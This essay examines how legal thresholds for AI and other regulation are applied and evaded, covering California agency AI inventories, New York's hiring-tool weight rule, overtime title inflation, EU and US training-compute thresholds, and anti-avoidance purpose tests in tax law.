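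Some agencies also over-reported. Six of them withdrew seven of the 15 systems that agencies had reported as high-risk. Most of the withdrawals look right. Two of the systems were traffic research tools that affected no particular person, one monitored computers for cyberattacks, and another had automated features that the agency had switched off. Officials evidently had trouble with the definition, and some reported too much when unsure.

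The department's checks caught only systems wrongly reported as high-risk. The department questioned and met agencies that had reported a high-risk system, helped those that changed their minds to amend their answers, and agreed with every withdrawal. The report describes no similar check on agencies that said they had none, though they could submit a late entry.

Officials also changed the wording of the test as they applied it. The transportation department wrote that it withdrew one traffic tool because the tool did not "replace or substantially assist" human decisions, but the word "substantially" is not in the statute. The Department of Technology asked whether a system's output served "immediate decision making" or fed into a broader review. Human review does not put a system outside the definition, as COMPAS shows, but an agency could easily take the question to mean that it does.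 Prison staff are taught never to rely on the COMPAS score alone and can override it, and their department still listed the system.

Only one of the eight listed systems dealt with hiring. In spring 2025 a state university campus began testing a customised GPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's models, to pick out applicants who met a job's minimum qualifications. The campus ended the trial that October. The other agencies may hire without scoring or ranking software, or some may have decided that theirs doesn't count.

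City & State (2026) reports that New York City also relies on its agencies to declare their own AI tools. The practice came up in a review by the State Comptroller, and the city's technology office replied that it had documented a record number of tools in its latest annual report.

US federal agencies publish inventories as well. The combined 2024 inventory, as first released by the White House, listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, and agencies had classed 227 of them, about 13 percent, as affecting people's rights or safety. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget merged those two classes into one "high-impact" class. It covers uses where the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, which is a stricter condition than California's "assist". If the recruiter in the hiring example reads 500 applications with the score beside each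 one, an official could reasonably say that the score assists her but is not a principal basis for her choices. A low count of high-impact uses may therefore reflect low risk, or just how officials see their own reliance on software.

### How much of the doubt was honest

The best early measure of how often classification is unclear comes from people who were classifying other organisations' systems and had no duties that depended on the result. In the 2023 exercise described in the first section, the appliedAI Initiative and several partner companies classified systems using questions drawn from drafts of the AI Act. They classed 18 percent as high-risk, 42 percent as low-risk and one system as possibly prohibited, and left about 40 percent unclear. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, while the European Commission had expected 5 to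 15 percent.

These figures probably overstate the doubt a provider would have about its own product, because the group worked from short public descriptions and a provider knows far more. The appliedAI Initiative also exists to speed up the use of AI in industry and was lobbying for clearer rules, so finding a large share of unclear cases helped its argument.

The doubt also varied widely by field. In accounting and finance, seven of ten systems were unclear. In human resources, nine of ten were clearly high-risk and one was unclear. The clear cases included software that drew up a personality profile from a one-minute video in which an applicant explained why she wanted the job. The difficulties the group reported with the employment category concerned the allocation of tasks and the kinds of contract that count as employment, not whether a tool that evaluates applicants belongs on the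 list. A company that sold the hiring system from the first section could hardly have claimed to be in honest doubt under the draft Act.

The group assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe. California's withdrawn entries fit that assumption, but the 198 earlier replies, which reported no high-risk systems, do not. In any case, the 2023 figures are out of date. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the exercise did not take account of the filter in Article 6(3).

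A later study by the same institute, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used legal experts, a language model and manual checks to classify the riskiest product of each of 628 German AI startups. It could not classify 69 of the products, or 11 percent, and about a quarter of the rest were high-risk. The lower share of unclear cases may be partly due to the final text of the Act. But the two studies used different samples and methods, so the difference between their percentages can't be read as a trend.

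### Managers at $455 a week

None of this evidence directly shows an organisation rearranging itself to avoid a rule, but a study of American overtime pay comes much closer. Under the federal Fair Labor Standards Act, most employees get one and a half times their normal pay for hours beyond 40 a week. Employers need not pay this to managers whose salary reaches a threshold, which for years was $455 a week.

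If a front-desk clerk earns $440 for a 40-hour week but works 50 hours, her hourly rate is $11 and her employer owes her $165 a week in overtime. If the employer raises her salary by $15 and calls her a manager, it no longer owes her the overtime.

Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023), in *Too Many Managers*, looked for signs of this calculation in job listings from 2010 to 2018. They compared how often salaried jobs carried managerial titles on either side of the overtime rule's threshold of $455 a week. Responsibility tends to rise with pay, so managerial titles should become gradually more common as salaries rise, but they should not jump at exactly $455 unless employers have the rule in mind. The researchers found an almost five-fold increase in managerial titles just above the threshold. One of these titles was "Director of First Impression", for a job that was otherwise a front-desk clerk's.

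The size of the jump is less certain than its existence. Cohen and colleagues put the increase at 89 percent in a January 2021 draft, and the large revision since then suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how the increase is measured.

They also tested whether some companies just like grand titles, by comparing the same company across states. Companies used such titles more in states where they had greater bargaining power over their workers, especially in industries with many overtime violations. Differences between companies can't account for that, though differences between the jobs they offer in each state might. The titles didn't seem to be real promotions either, because workers who held them gained nothing later in wages or careers. The pattern also matched the lawsuits and government action over unpaid wages. The study estimates that employers avoid about 13.5 percent of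 compensation costs for each such manager, which comes to $4 billion a year in overtime, according to CBS News' *Companies save billions of dollars by giving employees fake "manager" titles*.

The jump at the threshold is strong evidence that employers weren't simply confused about what a manager is, because confused employers would make mistakes at every salary, without a cluster just above $455. It's harder to say whether they were avoiding the law or breaking it. Raising a salary to the threshold is lawful, but the National Law Review points out that the Department of Labor looks at what employees do, and a title doesn't settle whether they are exempt. A "Director of First Impression" who does a clerk's work is still owed overtime, however much she earns above $455. The title seems to work mainly because few workers or inspectors check the duties behind it, and nobody can tell from a job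 listing alone which of these employers would lose in court.

New York's rule about weights has a similar cutoff. If employers published their formulas, a researcher could check whether the weights given to scores cluster just below the top weight. The law does not require employers to publish the formulas of tools they have classified as exempt.

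## Can a fixed number define the trigger?

The employers that turned clerks into managers were targeting a numerical threshold, and New York's rule about weights gives employers another one to target. Lawmakers know firms do this but still write numbers into triggers because a vaguer test is harder for everyone to apply.

### What a bright line buys

A bright-line threshold is a trigger set by a number or a plain fact, so applying it takes no judgment. The economic case for one rests on Kaplow's distinction between rules, such as these thresholds, and standards. The lawmaker works out a rule's content once, in advance, while everyone who wants to obey a standard has to work out what it requires, usually with a lawyer. The case for a rule is therefore stronger the more often a situation arises.

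Suppose a numerical trigger for hiring software costs an agency $2 million in studies and consultation, while a phrase like "substantially assist" costs $500,000. An employer spends $500 checking itself against the number, or $5,000 on a legal opinion about the phrase. The number saves each employer $4,500, so the savings cover the agency's extra $1.5 million once about 330 employers have used it. A law that covers every employer in a large city would easily reach that many.

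A fixed number also makes enforcement cheaper. An inspector with a payroll list can tell whether a firm has 50 employees, and the firm's lawyers have little room to dispute the answer.

A fixed number covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, which lawyers call being over- and underinclusive. Lawmakers can reduce these errors by writing a more detailed rule, for instance with different limits for different jobs. Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is and when its content is set are separate choices, since both rules and standards can be simple or complicated. But a more detailed rule also has more limits that people can arrange their affairs to avoid, as tax lawmakers have found.

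### The notch

How many employers move depends on how their costs change at the threshold. Economists call a threshold a notch if crossing it makes the total bill jump. An ordinary tax bracket causes no such jump, because the higher rate applies only to income above the bracket's lower limit.

New York's rule about weights creates a notch in employers' costs. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by combining the software's score with a recruiter's rating. The rule covers the tool once the score has more than half the weight, and the employer then pays $40,000 a year for the audit, legal advice and notices. If each percentage point of weight on the score saves $1,000 in recruiters' time, cutting the weight to 50 percent costs the employer $1,000 for every point it gives up.

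| Weight the employer would choose without the law | Cost of cutting it to 50 | Cost of complying | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | $5,000 | $40,000 | Cut |
| 70 | $20,000 | $40,000 | Cut |
| 85 | $35,000 | $40,000 | Cut |
| 95 | $45,000 | $40,000 | Comply |

Every employer that would have picked a weight between 51 and 89 ends up at 50. The law then covers only the few that rely on the score almost completely, and a chart of employers' weights would show a spike at 50 with a gap above it. The size of the gap depends on the fixed cost of complying. If that cost were $10,000, only employers between 51 and 59 would move to 50.

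If the cost of the duties instead rose by $400 with each point of weight, nobody would cut the weight, because each point would still bring in $1,000. Some duties can grow this way, such as how often or how thoroughly an auditor tests the tool, but notifying applicants can't, because an employer either does it or doesn't. Notices are cheap, though, so a law could require them from everyone who uses a score, whatever its weight.

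New York's penalties do little to close the gap, at least at first. According to Perkins Coie's *New York City Adopts Final Rules* (2023), an employer that misjudges the line risks at most $500 on the day of its first violation, and fines of up to $1,500 start only after that.

### How much firms and taxpayers bunch

Researchers have measured this behaviour best in tax records. For example, if a tax takes 10 percent of incomes up to 100,000 rupees and 11 percent of the whole of any larger income, someone who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000, while someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 89,890. Anyone earning between 100,000 and about 101,120 would take home more by earning exactly 100,000.

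Pakistan's income tax jumped at certain income cutoffs. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used administrative tax records to count the people who reported incomes on each side of these cutoffs. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, compares the excess of taxpayers just below each cutoff with the number who remain in the range just above it where earning less would leave them with more after tax. If people knew the rules and could adjust their incomes freely, that range would be empty.

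Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching below the tax cutoffs. But most taxpayers in the ranges just above them had not moved, even though earning less would have left them with more after tax. A jump in tax at a cutoff provokes a big response even from people who would barely react to an ordinary tax rate, but many others don't respond because they don't know about the cutoff or can't easily change what they earn. I suspect employers using hiring software face fewer such obstacles to staying below an AI trigger. A vendor can change the default weight for all its customers in one update, and it has a commercial reason to tell them why.

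It is harder to stay below a threshold that counts people. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied all French firms from 1995 to 2007. It started from a standard economic model in which more talented managers run larger firms, which predicts a smooth spread of firm sizes. It then used the surplus of firms just under 50 employees, and the shortage just above, to estimate how costly managers think the laws are.

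Garicano and colleagues estimated that cost as equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, and the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. These figures depend on their model and leave out what workers gain from the laws. But part of the loss comes from productive firms staying small, which nobody wanted. An AI trigger could do similar damage if it led an employer to give less weight to an accurate, fair tool and more to a careless recruiter.

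A French firm that wants to stay at 49 workers has to do without a fiftieth or conceal that one exists. The employer in New York only has to change a number in a formula, possibly without reducing the software's influence.

### A weight of 40 that decides almost everything

Arrangement (d) in the first section paired the score with a criterion that nearly every applicant met. A version with a real recruiter is harder to spot. The software scores all 10,000 applicants from 0 to 100, the recruiter rates all of them on the same scale, and the employer ranks them by

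0.4 × score + 0.6 × rating.

The score has a weight of 40 and the rating a weight of 60. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule covers a score that outweighs every other criterion, but this score weighs less than the rating.

How far a criterion moves a ranking also depends on how much it differs from one applicant to the next. If the recruiter gave everybody 70, her rating would have no effect at any weight. Say the software's scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points, while the recruiter's ratings have one of 2, so nearly all her ratings lie between 66 and 74. If the two are independent, their contributions to the variance of the final figure, the usual statistical measure of spread, simply add up:

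(0.4 × 20)² + (0.6 × 2)² = 64 + 1.44 = 65.44.

The software's part is 64 out of 65.44, or about 98 percent.

Suppose the software's score counts for 40 percent of an applicant's total and the recruiter's rating for 60 percent. The software gives Anna 80 and Ben 60. The recruiter prefers Ben and rates him 74 against Anna's 70, which for her is a big difference. Anna still wins, with a total of 74 to Ben's 68.4. To make up for the software's 20-point gap, the recruiter would have to rate Ben more than 13 points above Anna, and she rarely rates applicants that far apart. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, the final ranking puts two randomly chosen applicants in the software's order about 95 percent of the time and in the recruiter's order about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

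A recruiter who spends five seconds on each of 10,000 applications has no basis for telling them apart and will probably give most of them about the same mark, even if no one plans it.

The other two cases in New York's rule might still apply. Sole reliance is hard to argue, because the employer also considered the rating, if only on paper. The Department would have a better argument that the score overruled a human conclusion, since the recruiter preferred Ben. The employer would answer that she supplied a rating and never reached a conclusion. The rule doesn't define "conclusion", so the number no longer provides the certainty it was meant to.

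The comparison also treats each criterion separately. An employer could have the software produce one score for skills and another for experience, each with a weight of 30, and give the recruiter's rating a weight of 40. The software's scores would then carry 60 percent of the total weight, but neither would outweigh the rating.

### Why a better number is hard to find

The trigger could use the share of variance instead of the stated weight, and cover any tool whose outputs together account for more than, say, half. This would catch the employer above, but it has two problems, one of them statistical.

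The simple sum works only if the score and the rating are independent, and a recruiter who sees the score while she rates will tend to agree with it. Suppose the score and the rating each contribute a standard deviation of 6 points to the total, and their correlation is 0.8. The variance of the total is then 36 + 36 + 57.6 = 129.6. The 57.6 comes from the correlation and belongs to neither alone. The software's share is 28 percent if the employer credits the 57.6 to the recruiter, and 72 percent if an auditor credits it to the software. Whether the software crosses a 50 percent threshold would therefore depend on how the 57.6 is assigned, and the employer would choose the method unless the rule specified one.

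The software's share also changes with the applicants and with how the recruiter rates them. If the same recruiter has more time for the next vacancy and her ratings have a standard deviation of 15, the share falls from 98 percent to 44 percent under the same formula. The employer therefore can't know in advance whether the law covers it, and knowing that was its main benefit from a fixed number. The law could instead base the share on last year's applicants. New York's bias audits already have to use historical data where enough exists, and the same records would show how much the score had varied. But here too, an employer that considers itself outside the law doesn't have to keep them.

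### Counting the arithmetic in advanced models

Laws on the most capable AI models count something that a firm can't change by editing a contract or a formula, namely the arithmetic used to train the model. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is the best documented. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the figure. A provider can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For many language models, it can use

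C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. A model with 110 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9.9 × 10^24, just under the line. Two percent more text would take it over.

The 10^25 threshold is less exact than it looks because providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 could have used 10.4 × 10^24. Any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 therefore leaves some doubt about whether the threshold was crossed, and the provider has good reason to choose the method that gives the smaller number.

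The EU combines a fixed threshold with case-by-case judgment. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model that passes 10^25 is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but if it can't substantiate the argument, the model stays in the stricter class. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider that trains to 9.9 × 10^24 therefore avoids the automatic duties but still risks designation. Staying below the threshold still helps the provider, because the Commission has to notice the model and make the case for designating it.

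The same guidelines take a similar approach to the lower class of general-purpose models, which starts at about 10^23 training operations for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. A model trained with ten times that amount does not qualify if all it can do well is transcribe speech, but a smaller model does if it is unusually versatile.

The European Commission sets a different threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The reasoning is that changing a large model takes more computation than making the same change to a small one, so a fixed number would be unfair to those who work on large models. The threshold is very generous, since fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of data, typically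 takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

The one-third rule also sets an oddly high limit for modifying very large models. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, a modifier could use 1.9 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, nearly twice the amount that would put a new model in the top class. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a sixth of the limit when the figure is known. This sensibly avoids rewarding modifiers for not knowing the figure. The European Commission calls the criterion mainly forward-looking and expects few modifiers to meet it now.

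### Thresholds that age

In the summer of 2025, France and Germany were pressing the European Commission to raise the 10^25 threshold to spare local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025). By the next spring, tens of models were expected to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Commission still hadn't committed to a change, but it had put a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal document cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the number when technology makes that necessary, and it can do so without a new vote on the Act. The text as amended in July 2026 still has 10^25, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties attached to it with fines since August.

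California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test includes a developer's affiliates, so a company can't avoid it by moving the model into a small subsidiary. The operation count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other modifications. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether the definitions need updating.

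The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Matching thresholds help developers, but a developer below one state's thresholds is now below the other's too.

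### Ability without counted training

All these thresholds assume that more training computation means a more capable model. Developers have at least two ways to weaken that link.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes how this separates what a model can do when deployed from the training run that originally produced the ability. Whether the student crosses a compute threshold can then depend on which computation the law counts. Suppose training the parent took 5 × 10^25 operations, generating the training examples took 10^24, and training the student took 2 × 10^24. Counting everything gives 5.3 × 10^25, far above the EU threshold. The European Commission's guidelines leave out the computation used to train the parent, so the student's total is 3 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

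The guidelines count the computing used to generate synthetic examples, including those the developer throws away. But they don't count examples that are publicly accessible, because nobody could reliably tell them from other public data. A developer near the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, though this would also give competitors the data. New York's 2025 bill explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself used more than $5 million of computing.

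The other way is to use more computation when running the model. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a type of problem once in ten tries, and a checker can recognise a correct solution, 30 independent tries will produce at least one about 96 percent of the time, with no change to the model's training figure. This works best when answers are easy to check, as in mathematics or programming, and less well for tasks like judging which applicant would make a good nurse.

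Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU threshold, the revoked American reporting order of 2023 and Britain's voluntary approach all leave out computation at the time of use. He gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps 10^24 if it sampled repeatedly. The EU threshold lies between the two. This hundredfold ratio will vary by task, and Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call their own version of the comparison purely illustrative.

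*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes adding computation in use to the measure. This makes sense as a measure of ability, but a legal threshold needs a figure that exists before the duties start. A developer knows how much computation it used in training, but not how long its customers will let the model run on a task, which may vary from one customer to the next.

Still, a weak measure can be a decent first filter. Pistillo and Villalobos defend training thresholds because they identify potentially dangerous models easily, if imperfectly, and trigger a closer look. Ansari would also keep them for screening and add controls on use. The EU's presumption fits this view, since crossing the threshold starts an inquiry and the European Commission can also apply the rules to models below it.

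A threshold for training computation would not help job applicants. A small statistical model trained on a laptop can rank 10,000 CVs, and its training will never come near 10^23 operations. Training computation is at best a proxy for what a model can do, whereas hiring laws are about how much an employer lets the software decide. Hiring laws could still borrow the form of the EU's threshold, which creates a presumption that evidence can overturn in either direction.

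### Rules against staying under the line

Other fields have kept their numerical thresholds and added rules against evading them. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. If a bank knows that the same person made several transactions that day, the regulations count them as one, so three deposits of $9,000 would be reported. Making those deposits on three different days would avoid that rule, but section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime to structure transactions to evade the report, even if the money is lawful.

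The offence of structuring depends on purpose, and American courts and lawmakers have struggled with what prosecutors must prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler with a large casino debt had bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from a series of banks. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the bank's duty to report. Congress removed that requirement the same year. The broader offence then caught people it was hardly meant for, as the tax authorities seized money from small businesses whose cash came from ordinary sales. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money from an illegal source or money structured to hide another crime.

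A ban like this would cover an employer that moved a weight from 51 to 49 to escape an audit, but it would be much harder to enforce. Bank staff see the deposits and must report suspicious patterns, but nobody outside the company sees a weight change except perhaps the vendor, which may have suggested it.

Merger law uses a milder remedy. Companies planning a deal above a certain size, $126.4 million in 2025 and adjusted yearly, must notify the US antitrust authorities and wait before closing. Under section 801.90 of the premerger rules, any transaction or device that parties use to avoid this duty "shall be disregarded", and the duty depends on "the substance of the transaction". The parties owe whatever they would have owed without the arrangement, but the rule doesn't make avoidance a separate crime.

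The authorities took this view of the sale of Toshiba's medical-equipment business to Canon in 2016. Toshiba needed the money on its books before its financial year ended. Canon paid about $6.1 billion, mostly for an option to buy the voting shares. A company created for the deal bought the shares for less than $1,000 and held them, so on paper Canon didn't own the business until the antitrust reviews were over. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle. The arrangement failed legally, but the combined $5 million was less than a tenth of a percent of the price. In the terms of the first section, p was high and F was far too small.

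The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, comes closest to the problem of AI triggers. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Under Article 13, a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around those thresholds, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or other means. The European Commission can still designate a company that does. This wording would cover arrangement (c), which uses modules from three vendors. The rule works partly because only a handful of well-known companies could be gatekeepers, so the regulator can watch each one. New York's department would have to watch every employer in the city that hires with software.

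These provisions combine aggregation with a ban on evasion, and the two techniques suit different dodges. Aggregation requires no inquiry into motive. A rule that treated all the software's outputs as one criterion would catch an employer that splits a score in two, just as the same-day rule catches someone who makes three deposits in an afternoon. It would not catch an employer that uses a single score with a weight of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, because there is nothing to add. A ban on evasion can reach that formula, but only if someone can show why the employer chose it, and a weight of 40 looks like an ordinary management decision.

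## Can the law ask why a system was arranged as it was?

Tax authorities also face arrangements that look like ordinary business decisions. Many countries have responded with a purpose test, a rule that disregards an arrangement because of why somebody made it. If the employer in the hiring example cut the software's weight to 40 mainly to escape the audit, a purpose test would let the city apply the law as though the weight had never changed.

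### How strict the tax tests are

Australia's test requires the strongest tax motive. Part IVA, the 1981 version of its general anti-avoidance rule, applies only if somebody's dominant purpose was to get a tax benefit. The Federal Court of Australia said in *Minerva Financial Group Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Taxation* (2024) that the issue is whether "a reasonable person would conclude" that this was the purpose. Judges have to decide this from eight matters listed in the statute, not from the taxpayer's private thoughts. The eight include how the person carried out the scheme, its timing, its form and substance, and how it changed anybody's financial position.

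The taxpayer has to disprove the purpose. Macrae warns in *Navigating the whole new world of Part IVA disputes involving trusts* that even people with legitimate commercial aims need robust evidence to do this. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Merchant v Commissioner of Taxation* (2025), a family trust linked to the founder of the surfwear company Billabong sold Billabong shares to his own pension fund. The sale produced a large capital loss, which the trust could set against a gain from another sale, but control of the shares didn't really change. The taxpayers argued that the trial judge had looked at subjective intentions and overlooked some objective purposes. The appeal judges found no error in the ruling on purpose, so the trust lost the benefit of the loss.

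Part IVA doesn't apply to every arrangement that saves tax. In *Full Court of Australia rules against Commissioner on anti-avoidance claims*, Lebsanft and Gard describe a business restructure that used a return of share capital to repay loans. In December 2025 the Full Court held that Part IVA did not apply to the restructure, and the Commissioner then sought leave to appeal to the High Court.

Tax treaties set a lower bar. A treaty divides the right to tax cross-border income between two countries, and companies from elsewhere may route income through one of them to get the treaty's benefits. In 2017 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, added a principal purpose test to its model treaty. Under this test, a country can refuse a benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that getting it was "one of the principal purposes" of the arrangement. The taxpayer can still keep the benefit by establishing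 that granting it fits the treaty's object and purpose.

Courts are still working out what the tax authority has to prove. EY's *Delhi ITAT rules on principal purpose test* (2025) reports that an Indian tribunal wanted facts on the record proving that the arrangement was only for the treaty benefit, which is much more than "one of the principal purposes" seems to require. In *Sky High Leasing Company Ltd. v. ACIT (Intl. Tax)*, an Irish company that had leased three aircraft to the airline IndiGo claimed that the India-Ireland treaty protected its rent from Indian tax. A Mumbai tribunal agreed in 2025. It refused to apply the test because India had not issued the separate notification needed to bring the test into domestic law. According to Bloomberg Government's *India Court Decisions on MLI Require Separate Notifications*, the tribunal added that the test can't take away benefits that the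 two countries meant to give.

In 2024, Canada made its test for tax avoidance easier to meet. Section 245 of the *Income Tax Act* had exempted a transaction if the taxpayer undertook it "primarily for bona fide purposes" other than the tax benefit. It now covers a transaction unless it is reasonable to consider that the benefit was *not* one of its main purposes. Bloomberg Law's *Plan to Change Canada's Tax Avoidance Rule Raises More Questions* explains that the government wanted to cover transactions with a significant avoidance purpose, but not those where tax was simply a consideration.

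Under both versions, the rule applies only if the transaction also misuses or abuses the tax provisions. According to Advisor.ca's *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, the taxpayer has to refute the benefit and the purpose, and the government has to establish the abuse. Since 2024, a significant lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse, while the American economic substance doctrine makes substance a separate requirement.

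The Supreme Court of Canada applied the old version in *Deans Knight* (2023). Canadian companies normally can't keep using old tax losses after someone acquires control of them and changes the business, and control means a majority of the votes. A drug company with about $90 million in unused losses and other deductions made a deal that gave an investor about 79 percent of the equity but only 35 percent of the votes. The company then started a new investment business and used the deductions to shelter its income. The court held that the investor had gained the equivalent of control without a majority of the votes, and that this was abuse. An employer that keeps its software's weight at 49 percent is doing something similar.

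The United Kingdom's tax authority, HMRC, has the hardest test to meet. Under the *Finance Act 2013*, getting a tax advantage must have been a main purpose of the arrangements, and entering into them must be something that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". HMRC therefore loses if someone could reasonably regard the scheme as reasonable, even if the judge does not. Relevant factors include whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived, and whether the scheme exploits a shortcoming in the provisions. HMRC has to prove in court that the test is met.

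In the best-known British case, a company rewarded its two directors with gold bullion under a scheme meant to avoid income tax and social security contributions, with each director taking on an obligation to an employee trust. HMRC referred the scheme to the General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel, an independent group of tax specialists, whose *Opinion Notice* (2017) concluded that entering into the arrangements was not a reasonable course of action. The company appealed, and the case reached a tribunal in 2023. Tax Journal reports that it was the first in which HMRC had relied on a panel opinion. The tribunal held that the gold was taxable as earnings under ordinary law, so it did not have to apply the anti-abuse rule.

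| Test | How large the tax motive must be | What else must be true | Who proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Part IVA | The dominant purpose | The scheme produced a tax benefit | The taxpayer disproves both |
| Treaties, principal purpose test | One of the principal purposes | The benefit doesn't fit the treaty's object and purpose | The authority needs reasonable grounds on purpose; the taxpayer must show that the benefit fits |
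| Canada until 2024 | Larger than the genuine other purposes | Misuse or abuse of the tax provisions | The taxpayer on benefit and purpose; the government on abuse |
| Canada since 2024 | One of the main purposes | Misuse or abuse, which a lack of economic substance tends to indicate | The same |
| United Kingdom | One of the main purposes | Nobody could reasonably call the arrangement reasonable | HMRC on everything |

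Suppose a reasonable observer would attribute a deal 60 percent to business and 40 percent to tax, although courts don't measure motives in percentages. The deal passes Part IVA and the old Canadian test. A 40 percent tax motive is enough to meet the purpose requirement of the other three tests, so the outcome under those depends on the further condition in the table's third column.

### What losing costs

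A purpose test deters little if a taxpayer who loses pays only the tax it already owed. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca told Canada's Parliament that taxpayers used to think they might as well try a scheme, because the worst outcome was the tax plus some interest. Canada's 2024 amendments added a penalty of 25 percent of the extra tax. The British penalty is 60 percent, which in Tax Journal's view explains why so few people had taken these cases to a tribunal.

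The inequality from the first section, R + pF < C, shows how much a penalty matters. Let C be the tax at stake, and suppose the scheme's fees are 5 percent of C. With no penalty or interest, F equals C, and the scheme is worth trying unless the chance of losing is above 95 percent. The Canadian penalty lowers that break-even chance to 76 percent, and the British one lowers it to about 59 percent. A purpose rule for hiring software that only restored the audit duty would leave employers facing no penalty, as Canadian taxpayers did before 2024.

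Canada's penalty also encourages disclosure. It doesn't apply if the taxpayer reported the transaction to the government under the Act's disclosure rules, or if it reasonably relied on published guidance or court decisions about a nearly identical transaction.

### The adviser's business reason

The main weakness of a purpose test is that a good adviser will supply a business reason for the arrangement. The board minutes will record that the new structure simplifies administration or attracts investors, which may be partly true. An employer could just as easily record that it cut the software's weight in its decisions because managers wanted more say.

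Courts and tax authorities say they judge purpose from what people did. Accountancy Age's *HMRC invokes GAAR to clamp down on gold bullion tax avoidance schemes* (2017) quotes the British GAAR panel as seeing "no reason for the steps to involve gold, other than for tax purposes". A company that only wanted to reward its directors would have paid them in money, so using gold shows a tax purpose even if the company's minutes record a different one.

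In the English case *Mallalieu v Drummond* (1983), the barrister Ann Mallalieu claimed a tax deduction for the dark clothes she wore in court, saying she had thought only of her profession when buying them. The House of Lords held that she had also bought them to be warm and decent, whether or not this crossed her mind, because those results were inseparable from buying clothes. English judges still treat purpose as subjective intention, unlike Australian judges under Part IVA. But they don't settle it "simply by asking the decision maker", and they distinguish a purpose from a mere effect.

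That distinction caused problems for HMRC in *The Commissioners for HMRC v Burlington Loan Management DAC* (2026), decided by the Court of Appeal in London. The failed bank Lehman Brothers owed a company in the Cayman Islands about £90.7 million in interest. Britain would have taken 20 percent of it in tax, which the company could not reclaim. The company sold its claim through a broker to Burlington, an Irish investment firm that could reclaim the tax under the treaty between Britain and Ireland. Burlington paid £83.55 million, so it stood to make about £7 million with the refund and lose about £11 million without it.

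The treaty withheld its benefit if "one of the main purposes" of anyone concerned with the sale was "to take advantage of" the article on interest. This wording is similar to the principal purpose test but older. HMRC had to prove the purpose, and it argued that the deal made no economic sense without the refund. The lower tribunals had found that Burlington's only purpose was profit and that the treaty was merely the setting for its offer.

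The Court of Appeal dismissed HMRC's appeal for a different reason. It held that taking advantage of a treaty means getting the benefit in a way that conflicts with the treaty's purpose. Britain had agreed that Irish residents would pay tax on such interest only in Ireland, and Burlington was a long-established Irish business that bought claims like this one at market prices. If the Cayman company had set up an Irish subsidiary, assigned the claim to it and taken the money back as dividends, the exclusion would plainly have applied. The judges added that a genuine commercial reason doesn't protect a deal under this wording but is still highly relevant.

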